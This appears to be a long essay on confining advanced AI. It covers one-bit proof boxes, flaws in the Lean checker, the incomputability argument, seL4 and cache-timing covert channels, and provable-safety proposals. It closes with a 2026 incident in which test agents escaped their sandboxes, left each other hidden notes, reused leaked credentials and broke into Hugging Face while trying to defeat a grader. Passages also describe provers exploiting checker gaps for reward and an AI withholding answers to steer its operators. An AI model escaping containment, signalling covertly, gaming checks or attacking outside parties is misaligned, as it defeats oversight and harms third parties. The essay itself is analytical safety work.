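The system can still convey information by withholding proofs. If people submit 20 theorems that it could prove, it can choose which proofs to withhold in 2²⁰ (about a million) ways, and so influence what they work on next. A commenter on the Arbital entry noted that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can cause trouble for this reason. Operators can reduce the problem by fixing the list of theorems beforehand and never treating a 0 as evidence that a theorem is false.

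Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, a program that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Lean uses type theory instead of set theory, but mathematicians can translate between versions of the two with some extra axioms, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The work of writing formal proofs has changed quickly. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can pack, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's system produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

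### Was the box useless?

Bob judges the box by whether it could help prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. He grants that it might advance some fields of mathematics by decades. But he thinks it would speed up research at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, by a week or a month, because its researchers spent most of their time working out which theorems to prove and almost never had a precise statement without knowing whether it was true.

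Alice suggests that the AI could propose theorems itself, such as the outline of a framework for building safe AI. Bob objects that this restores a rich output channel. The AI could hide a trick in the framework and so influence how people design later systems, even if every theorem about the framework were true.

Alice's example of a question for the box was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

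No readable version of the proof exists yet. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So far, most mathematicians have learned little beyond the fact that the hypothesis is true, which they would also have learned from Alice's box. Knowing this is still valuable because many published theorems assume the hypothesis.

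In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

Both releases confirm that AI can produce great value within mathematics, which Bob had already granted, but they provide almost no evidence about containment. Claude is a general-purpose model. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided its search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so ideas passed in both directions. OpenAI published whole papers for people to read. A sealed prover working on 722 chosen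 statements could have output at most 722 bits, or about 90 characters of text.

Software verification gives a better reason to doubt that the box is useless. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that someone who wants to know whether a program meets its specification needs to know only that a proof exists. Proving this by hand has taken a lot of work. The engineers behind seL4, a small operating-system core, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the program. If people wrote both the program and the specification, one bit from a sealed prover could replace most of that work, including the work of verifying parts of an AI container.

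Security engineers therefore have many of the ready-made questions that MIRI's researchers lacked. This weakens Bob's charge but doesn't fully answer it, because securing one laboratory's software wouldn't stop another laboratory from building a dangerous system.

### Proving the wrong statement

A sound checker confirms only that the formal statement it receives has been proved, and people may have written down the wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

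That mistake would do little harm, since a false statement has no proof. Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous because any statement can be proved from them. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found contradictory assumptions in an early version of CombiBench, a set of test problems for AI provers. They ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases the software proved that something was wrong. Many problems appear in several variants, so these figures don't give an error rate. Lean's arithmetic is a common source of errors, because it defines division by zero as zero and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as zero.

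The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean because experts had already defined the zeta function in Mathlib. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The statement behind a recent AI proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and considered the proof the strongest evidence that the statement was right. That inference is reasonable if the prover is honest, but a hostile prover might have succeeded because a definition was wrong. A prover that also writes the definitions partly chooses what it proves, which is what Bob warned against.

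People can also read too much into the presence of code. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more.

Even when the theorem checked by a computer matches the one stated in a paper, the two proofs may differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's paper on the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. The theorem that Lean checked still holds, but the check doesn't establish that the paper's reasoning is correct. A sealed prover avoids this problem because nobody reads its argument.

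### Mistakes in the checker

A small program called the *kernel* decides whether Lean accepts a proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The kernel accepted it because of a programming mistake. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it too, because of an unrelated mistake. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after they received the report.

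Someone had reported and fixed the nanoda mistake about a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Two checkers give much less protection than you would expect from their separate failure rates if a prover knows the weaknesses of both and can exploit them in one proof.

Paulson (2026), who has worked on proof assistants for decades, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher using a cybersecurity model had found several more mistakes in the kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. So independent checkers do help, although people found these mistakes by looking for them.

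A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker is sound. Claude wrote such a checker, con-leche, and its proof, under close supervision from Joachim Breitner of the Lean Focused Research Organization. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that users must still trust the official Lean kernel, which checked the proof, and the consistency of set theory, which the proof assumes. The compiler that turned con-leche into a working program might also contain mistakes, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version of con-leche in another programming language.

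Con-leche also partly answers Bob. Anyone could have stated the theorem "this checker never accepts a false proof" in advance, and knowing that it holds makes Bob's own design safer. But Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, so people needed far more than one bit from Claude.

### Mistakes around the checker

Lean source files can contain programs that run while Lean builds the proof. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox first, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

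Lean's July 2026 release notes describe a flaw that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could make it accept any theorem. Lean recommends checking proofs that may be dishonest separately, and the flaw didn't affect that method. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes another flaw, outside the kernel, that made Lean display a very short and meaningless "proof" of the theorem as correct.

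People found those two flaws by looking for errors, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese AI prover, gained credit through an earlier flaw without anyone asking it to. Its developers had rewarded it in training for proofs that Lean accepted, and some versions of Lean failed to warn about a certain kind of gap. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identified at least three of its published solutions that relied on this missing warning.

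Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, then audited every proof that the smaller version of the prover got past Lean on PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. With 32 attempts per problem, they discarded 4 proofs from ordinary sampling and 11 from a tree search; with 128 attempts, they discarded 8 and 19. All the discarded proofs had also passed the usual text search for the word that marks an unfinished proof.

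This resembles the evolved creatures that exploited faulty physics, since training rewards whatever passes the test. Deliberate attacks seem to be rarer. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being asked. That is mildly reassuring about current agents, but a sealed box is meant for systems whose intentions nobody can confirm.

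The mathematicians who checked the Riemann proof guarded against all these kinds of mistake. Sutherland (2026) recorded the results on the first day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code proves a different theorem | Compare its statement with Mathlib's | Match |
| The proof relies on a hidden assumption | List every axiom it uses | Only the three standard ones |
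| Lean skipped part of the proof while building it | Run all 175,187 compiled files through the kernel again | All accepted |
| Lean's kernel has a bug | Run nanoda | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| The checkers' programmers made a mistake | Run con-leche | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |

The separate checkers read an exported file that contains the steps of the proof but no executable code. The file is about 62 gigabytes when unpacked.

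Bob's box would need these precautions and also a defence against attacks on its checker, which would have to read a file that size from a system that might be hostile. A mistake in how the checker reads the file could give that system control of it. This is a good reason to limit the output to one bit in hardware and to destroy the checker afterwards. A compromised checker could then output a false 1, but nothing else. The harm would depend on the question. A false result about prime numbers would mislead mathematicians, while a false proof that a container was secure might lead people to rely on that container.

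### Widening the box with interactive proofs

With an ordinary proof, the prover can show that a solution exists by presenting one, but showing that none exists may make the proof impractically long. A later proposal would therefore replace the fixed proof with an *interactive proof*, in which the checker asks the prover a series of unpredictable questions.

For example, a colour-blind person can test a claim that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. They hide the balls behind their back, swap them or leave them alone at random, show them again and ask whether they swapped them. If the balls really look the same, the other person can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is

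(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. The checker becomes nearly certain of a fact that it cannot see for itself.

Computer scientists have proved that a fast checker with secret random numbers can verify the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an enormous amount of time. This covers perfect play in many games and proofs that no solution exists.

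Operators could use this to get whole designs safely from a confined AI. They would write a precise specification and ask for the shortest design that meets it, taking the first in alphabetical order if there is a tie. Only one design fits that description, so the AI cannot choose between a harmless design and one with a hidden trick. The operators can recover the design one bit at a time by asking whether the first bit is a 1, then whether the second is, and so on. Once they know its length, a 1,000-bit design takes 1,000 questions.

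This answers part of Bob's warning about rich channels, but it depends on a complete specification. The shortest design that meets a careless specification may be dangerous even if the AI did nothing to make it so, just as Sims's tall towers met his requirement for speed by falling over. Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for most of what people want from advanced AI. Even with one, the prover may need far too much time, because the theorem limits only its memory use.

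The AI can still refuse to answer. It might fail to prove anything about designs it dislikes until its operators give up and ask about one it prefers. They could replace a system that seemed uncooperative, but they would find it hard to tell refusal from inability because they don't know how difficult their questions are. They could instead decide in advance which question would follow each possible answer, including silence. That would stop the AI from influencing their plans along the way, but it would also prevent them from using what they learned to ask better questions.

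## The proof that containment is incomputable, and what it covers

A small program can check a proof, however clever the system that wrote it. Operators of a confined AI would like a similar program that could read the code of any AI system and decide whether running it would harm anyone. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can get this right every time, and concludes that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

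### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine which will happen in every case. Suppose a program called Halt could always correctly determine whether a given program would finish on a given input. Someone could then write another program, Contrary, that reads the code of a program P and uses Halt to check whether P would finish if it received its own code as input. Contrary runs for ever if P would finish, and stops if P would not.

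When Contrary receives its own code as input, it runs for ever if Halt predicts that it will finish, and stops if Halt predicts that it won't. Halt is wrong either way, so a Halt that is always right cannot exist. Whether a program will finish is therefore an *undecidable* question, which means that no single program can answer it correctly for every case in a finite time. Many individual cases are still easy, such as a program that counts down from ten and stops.

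### From halting to harm

Write R for the program of an AI system and D for its input, which may describe the state of the world. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that somebody has written a function that always finishes and is never wrong:

Harm(R, D) = true if running R on D harms people, and false otherwise

They then take any program T with any input I, and build a new program called HaltHarm:

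1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T finishes, so

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true ⟺ T halts on I

Anyone who had Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. HaltHarm never has to run, because Harm only analyzes its code. For instance, if T searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and halts when it finds one, Harm would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether HaltHarm is dangerous.

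Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Their Control program uses Harm to determine whether the machine would harm people, then blocks or allows it accordingly, so Control cannot work without Harm.

To apply this argument about programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any other program, that its possible inputs include everything those programs could receive, and that it has at least one operation that harms people. Predicting what the machine will do is then as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

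The proof does not depend on the program being intelligent. By the same reasoning, no program can decide for every phone app whether it will ever delete the user's photographs. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people safely use phones every day without such a guarantee, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the checking program would be unusable in practice. If it ran for a long time, its operators would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain it.

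### Recognising a superintelligence

The paper's other result is that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived. It rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs do, then no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it. Displaying superintelligence is such a property, so no test can recognise every superintelligent program and reject all the rest.

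Rice's theorem covers only what a program does when it runs, but Alfonseca and colleagues present it a little too broadly, as if it covered every property of a program. It doesn't cover a program's length or whether its code contains an instruction to open a network connection, and both are easy to check. This matters for containment because an operator can enforce a rule about permitted instructions without predicting what the program will do.

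It is also unclear how much people lose without a universal test. An examiner can recognise a brilliant chess program from its games, without needing a method that works for every program. A system that performs badly on purpose is harder to assess, but Rice's theorem adds little to that difficulty, because a test can miss a hidden ability even in a simple program.

### What the theorem leaves possible

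Popular summaries often presented the paper as a proof that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), arguing mainly that the theorem is about a procedure that works for all programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Likewise, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

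A slightly more useful example is a gate between a confined AI and its operator:

1. Wait up to one hour for the AI to supply a whole number a.
2. If a number arrives in time, print the remainder when a is divided by 2.
3. Otherwise, print 0.

The remainder is always 0 or 1, so the gate can print only 0 or 1. This proof holds even if the AI behind the gate is HaltHarm or something worse. Nobody can say in general which number the AI will supply, or whether it will supply one at all, but the operator can limit what gets out without knowing this or predicting harm.

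The impossibility proof assumes that isolation works. Alfonseca and colleagues treat running T as harmless because a Turing machine, the idealised computer in the theory, has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm becomes dangerous only when it reaches HarmHumans(). If operators removed every operation of that kind, no program on the machine could do harm, and Harm would be correct if it always returned "false". Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a property that no program has. Removing those operations amounts to Lampson's rule of total isolation and has the same practical difficulties.

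A cautious checker is possible too. It has to satisfy only one condition:

approves (R, D) ⟹ running R on D harms nobody

A cautious checker may also reject safe programs. It could approve only programs that come with a valid proof of safety. It could also stop after an hour and reject anything it hadn't finished checking, which deals with Rahwan's problem. The theorem implies that any cautious checker that always finishes must reject infinitely many safe cases, because a finite number of mistakes could be corrected with a list. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best anyone can hope for is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. With a cautious checker, however, all of those errors can be rejections of safe programs.

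The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with one kilobyte of memory and no outside input has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will never finish. Its halting problem is therefore solvable in principle, but running it for that many steps would take far too long to be practical.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the *busy beaver* problem to show how hard even tiny programs can be to understand. The problem is to find which Turing machine with n internal states writes the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, nobody knew the answer for n = 5. About 40 five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved that they did. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, found the answer in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. That supports CSER's point that people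 can solve particular cases of an undecidable problem. But it took decades to understand machines with five states, and an AI model is vastly larger.

### Programs worth confining

Programs that people can verify completely tend not to need confinement. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) grants that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code. He judges the control problem by its hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and thinks people can make such a system safer but never completely safe. He writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when human survival is at stake.

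Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar objection to verifying a superintelligence. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Engineers have used it for tasks such as train scheduling, where it works by restricting the programs and their inputs. A machine that helped to end epidemics or poverty would need powerful sensors and would take the whole state of the world as its input. People would want such a machine because they couldn't work out its answers themselves, so they couldn't predict those answers either.

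CSER replies that developers could build even a very capable AI so that it didn't run arbitrary programs. That may be possible, but today's coding agents routinely write and run new programs. CSER also accepts that complex systems can have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

Still, people can often limit a system's behaviour without being able to predict it. AlphaGo's engineers would not have guessed its 37th move against Lee Sedol, but they could be sure it would be legal. Haider argues that complete control of advanced AI, defined as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable. A Go program is not fully predictable, but this causes no trouble because a Go move can do very little, far less than a page of advice could.

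### seL4, a container with a proof

Engineers can therefore try to prove that the AI's container holds, rather than that the AI is safe. Among working operating systems, they have got furthest with seL4. It is a *kernel*, the core part of an operating system that controls the hardware and decides what every other program may access. seL4 is small enough for people to reason about. It had 8,830 lines of C code when NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre that developed it, announced a proof about information leaks.

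The kernel's engineers proved that its C code meets an abstract specification of what the kernel should do and that, for some types of processor, the machine code produced from the C does too. They also proved that the kernel can stop programs from reading or changing data without permission and from depriving other programs of resources they are entitled to. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the results also rule out classes of common programming errors, including the buffer overflows that attackers often exploit.

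These guarantees hold regardless of what the programs running on the kernel try to do. A hostile program gets the same access as a friendly one with the same permissions, so the guarantees don't require computing Harm.

They do depend on the hardware and on some unproved code. The main assumptions in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* are these:

| The proofs assume that | Why this matters |
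|---|---|
| The hardware works as modelled and nobody has tampered with it | A faulty chip, or a cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory, can break any guarantee |
| About 340 lines of low-level code (on Arm processors) are correct | This code handles entry to and exit from the kernel |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The proofs begin once the kernel is loaded and ready |
| No device that accesses memory directly misbehaves | Such a device could overwrite the kernel |
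| The hardware model includes every channel for information | This applies only to the proof about secrecy, and it is false |

The Foundation says of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The assumption about devices is also hard to meet for AI, because the graphics processors that run large models normally access memory directly. Engineers would have to verify the software that controls those processors, restrict the processors' memory access in some other way, or run the AI on ordinary machines and use seL4 only for the gate between those machines and everything else.

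A verified kernel doesn't make the whole system secure. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that designers still have to divide the system into suitable parts and set up the permissions correctly. Programmers also rely on the kernel's manual to learn how it responds to their programs' requests, but nobody had proved that the abstract specification used in the kernel's proofs matches the manual. Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that such proofs are now almost complete for a few important requests.

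### Leaks through timing

The covert channel that Lampson described in 1973, in which one program affects the speed of another, is still the main weakness in seL4's proof of secrecy. Modern processors keep recently used data in a *cache*, a small, fast memory that programs share. A confined program and an accomplice that take turns on one processor would therefore share its cache.

1. The accomplice fills the cache with its own data.
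2. To send a 1, the confined program reads a lot of its own memory, which pushes the accomplice's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The accomplice reads its data again and measures how long this takes. A slow reading means 1 and a fast one means 0.

Neither program touches the other's memory, so the kernel has enforced every permission correctly. As *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, the original verification did not model time, so its results could not cover a channel like this.

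Ge (2018) proposed in *Time Protection* that operating systems should separate programs in time as well as in memory, and built a version of seL4 that did so. Each program gets its own section of the larger caches. Small caches can't be divided this way, so the kernel clears them before another program takes over. It then waits until a fixed moment, because the time needed for clearing could reveal information.

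The method worked where the hardware allowed it, but the common x86 and Arm processors that Ge tested had no way to clear some of their internal memory. No change to the kernel can close the channels through that memory. Sison's group has since worked with ETH Zürich on an experimental processor design with an instruction that clears this memory and waits until a set time. The design also has a larger cache that software can divide and clear in sections.

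The proof is still unfinished. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes an attempt to extend the existing proof of secrecy to a version of seL4 that gives programs fixed turns in a fixed order. If the attempt succeeds, the result will hold only on processors with the necessary features. It also won't cover a cooling fan or any other channel that the hardware model leaves out.

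### Proving that actions are safe

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from the container to everything a powerful AI might do. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds on *proof-carrying code*, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. The paper proposes computers, drones and laboratory machines that run only software with a valid proof. An AI could write the program and its proof, but people would supply the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines. To release an engineered virus, a terrorist would have to get past the AI that designs molecules, the machine that makes DNA and the drone that spreads the virus, each of which would require its own proof of safety.

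They expect most of the powerful programs people deploy this way to be ordinary code, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other AI systems would translate these into code. Interpretability researchers would first have to learn to extract such methods from very large networks, which is a lot to assume.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AI. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. But a system can be safe even though nobody has found the proof, which might be far too long to write down. A proof also covers only the system its axioms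 describe, and an attacker who can heat the chip or alter its memory may be working outside those axioms.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts several such proposals into one framework with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that an output meets the specification according to the model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For a machine that makes DNA, the model would relate molecular structures to disease, and the specification would set the highest acceptable risk. The AI could remain a black box, because nothing it produces would take effect without the verifier's approval.

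An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model this accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe for n steps according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The guarantee weakens as n grows, much as in Turchin's calculation for repeated uses, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. Because nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, they suggest that the verifier check a plan against every response in a broad set. This is safer than relying on one confident forecast, but if the set is broad enough, hardly any useful plan will pass.

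They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must have a good model of the world, so such a model must be possible. This is less convincing, because a safety model has to cover every plan the AI might propose, while an attacker has to understand only the parts of the world its own plan depends on and can adjust the plan as it goes.

The specification may be the hardest part. The impossibility proof treats HarmHumans() as a routine that anyone could recognise, but nobody has a complete formal definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rough substitute may fail once a capable system optimises against it, but argue that other approaches to AI safety also rely on assumptions about the world and about what people want. They add that writing these assumptions down lets regulators and the public challenge them. This is an advantage even where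 the resulting guarantee is weak.

Proofs have become much easier to produce since 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro named writing verifiable code and proving it correct as the two hardest steps. Claude did both for the proof checker con-leche. The other two parts of the 2024 framework don't get easier at the same rate, because faster proving doesn't show whether a molecule is toxic. Bengio, who also worked on the framework, has an unfinished design called Scientist AI, whose Predictor could supply estimates about the world. For now the approach suits narrow tasks best, such as building a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA machine that can't make certain pathogens.

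### RAND's hypothesis

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have asked what would still work against a superintelligence if nobody could prove it safe. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, which summarises their report, they hypothesise that reliable safeguards are feasible if engineers base them on limits that no amount of intelligence removes, such as those of computation, information theory and physics. They want to make attacks slow, expensive and likely to be noticed, and don't claim that a perfect defence is possible.

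In their example, Alice sends Bob a message, and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. At first AIvan can find stored encryption keys, so Alice and Bob move the keys offline. As AIvan becomes more capable, they add shielding against radio signals and encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Their last resort is a *one-time pad*, a random key as long as the message that they use only once. For each bit m of the message, Alice adds a random key bit k and sends

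c = m + k (mod 2)

If AIvan intercepts c = 1, the message bit could be 1 with a key bit of 0, or 0 with a key bit of 1. Both key bits were equally likely, so

Pr(m | c) = Pr(m)

and AIvan knows no more than before. A cleverer AIvan does no better, because the intercepted bit contains nothing to work out.

Alice and Bob's encryption sets a limit that holds against any intelligence, but it protects a secret from an AI outside, whereas a container has to limit what an AI inside can do to the world. A confined system's operators want to read its messages, and encryption doesn't make them safe to read. Alice and Bob also have to create, exchange and hide their keys, and AIvan could attack any of those steps or the people who carry them out.

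Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may expose the attacker. They suggest requiring several people to approve important actions, or splitting a secret so that no one person holds all of it. Like a committee of gatekeepers, these measures help less if the same argument works on everyone.

Human attackers have already defeated some of these safeguards. The Stuxnet malware, for instance, reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant even though the plant's control computers were not connected to the internet. A safeguard that has failed against people needs strengthening before anyone relies on it against something more capable. Engineers would also need time to test and repair each safeguard, which they might not have if AI abilities grew very quickly.

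Vermeer is much less optimistic about stopping a rogue AI after it has spread around the world. In a separate RAND paper from November 2025, Vermeer concluded that existing tools for doing so were unlikely to be reliable. Measures that might slow the AI's spread would severely disrupt essential services, and they wouldn't fully work because the internet has too many alternative routes. Vermeer also considered releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one, but people might lose control of those as well.

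## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had already repaired one breach of the same test environment that month, and its agents were back on the internet about 47 hours later.

Models had got round tests before 2026. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its model o1 had been given a security challenge whose target failed to start, and had used a misconfigured part of the testing system to restart the target and obtain the answer. In the 2026 incidents, however, agents attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

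### The test and its isolation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. Each task names one flaw in a target program, and the agent must exploit it to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a *flag*, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because they would have hidden what the models could do.

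Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. Programming often requires downloading software packages, so OpenAI gave the agents access to an internal service that supplied packages and could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to get out.

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents also used the service to leave notes for one another, which made it a storage channel in Lampson's terms.

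About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with more safeguards.

### Warnings from April to July

Agents had started misusing the package service during training, months before the attack. The earliest file that OpenAI has traced dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open the online documents it needed, so it tried to reach the internet through the service and failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a data file left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own.

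By 26 May, agents had reached the internet this way. At about the same time, an OpenAI team discovered the notes and the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. A security alert the next day led staff to the test, but the on-call team advised that it could continue. The agents then used the service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. Staff discovered that agents had taken it over only when they were repairing it. They built a replacement, closed the openings they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the managers responsible for security incidents still didn't understand what the agents' messages meant.

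About six weeks before the July attack, OpenAI staff had noticed its two main elements, messages between agents and a route to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly describes these as missed warnings, and the headline of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) goes further.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

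Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service on 8 July. Several inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' access credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several of its computing clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

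Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company had already gone to the police, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company on 17 July to ask whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert showed OpenAI that agents were attacking its own research systems. This was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. So OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack a week after it had ended, and OpenAI (2026) made the connection public the following day.

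### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

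Most of the agents had started looking for a way to cheat because their task was impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

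Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had also read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could apparently have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat the check they expected.

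The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scoring worked. This was the most common reason agents gave for joining in, according to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary with the same title as the full report. Some were also looking for solutions to particular tasks. OpenAI's report emphasizes stealing solutions, but METR's explanation fits better with the fact that the agents could already produce the flags.

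Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board beforehand took part. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that other agents could learn from the result. An agent that was trying only to maximise its own score would not do this unless it had nothing to lose, which was sometimes true. Agents that organised these experiments looked for others with little working time left, and one argued that the agent it was trying to recruit had already disqualified itself.

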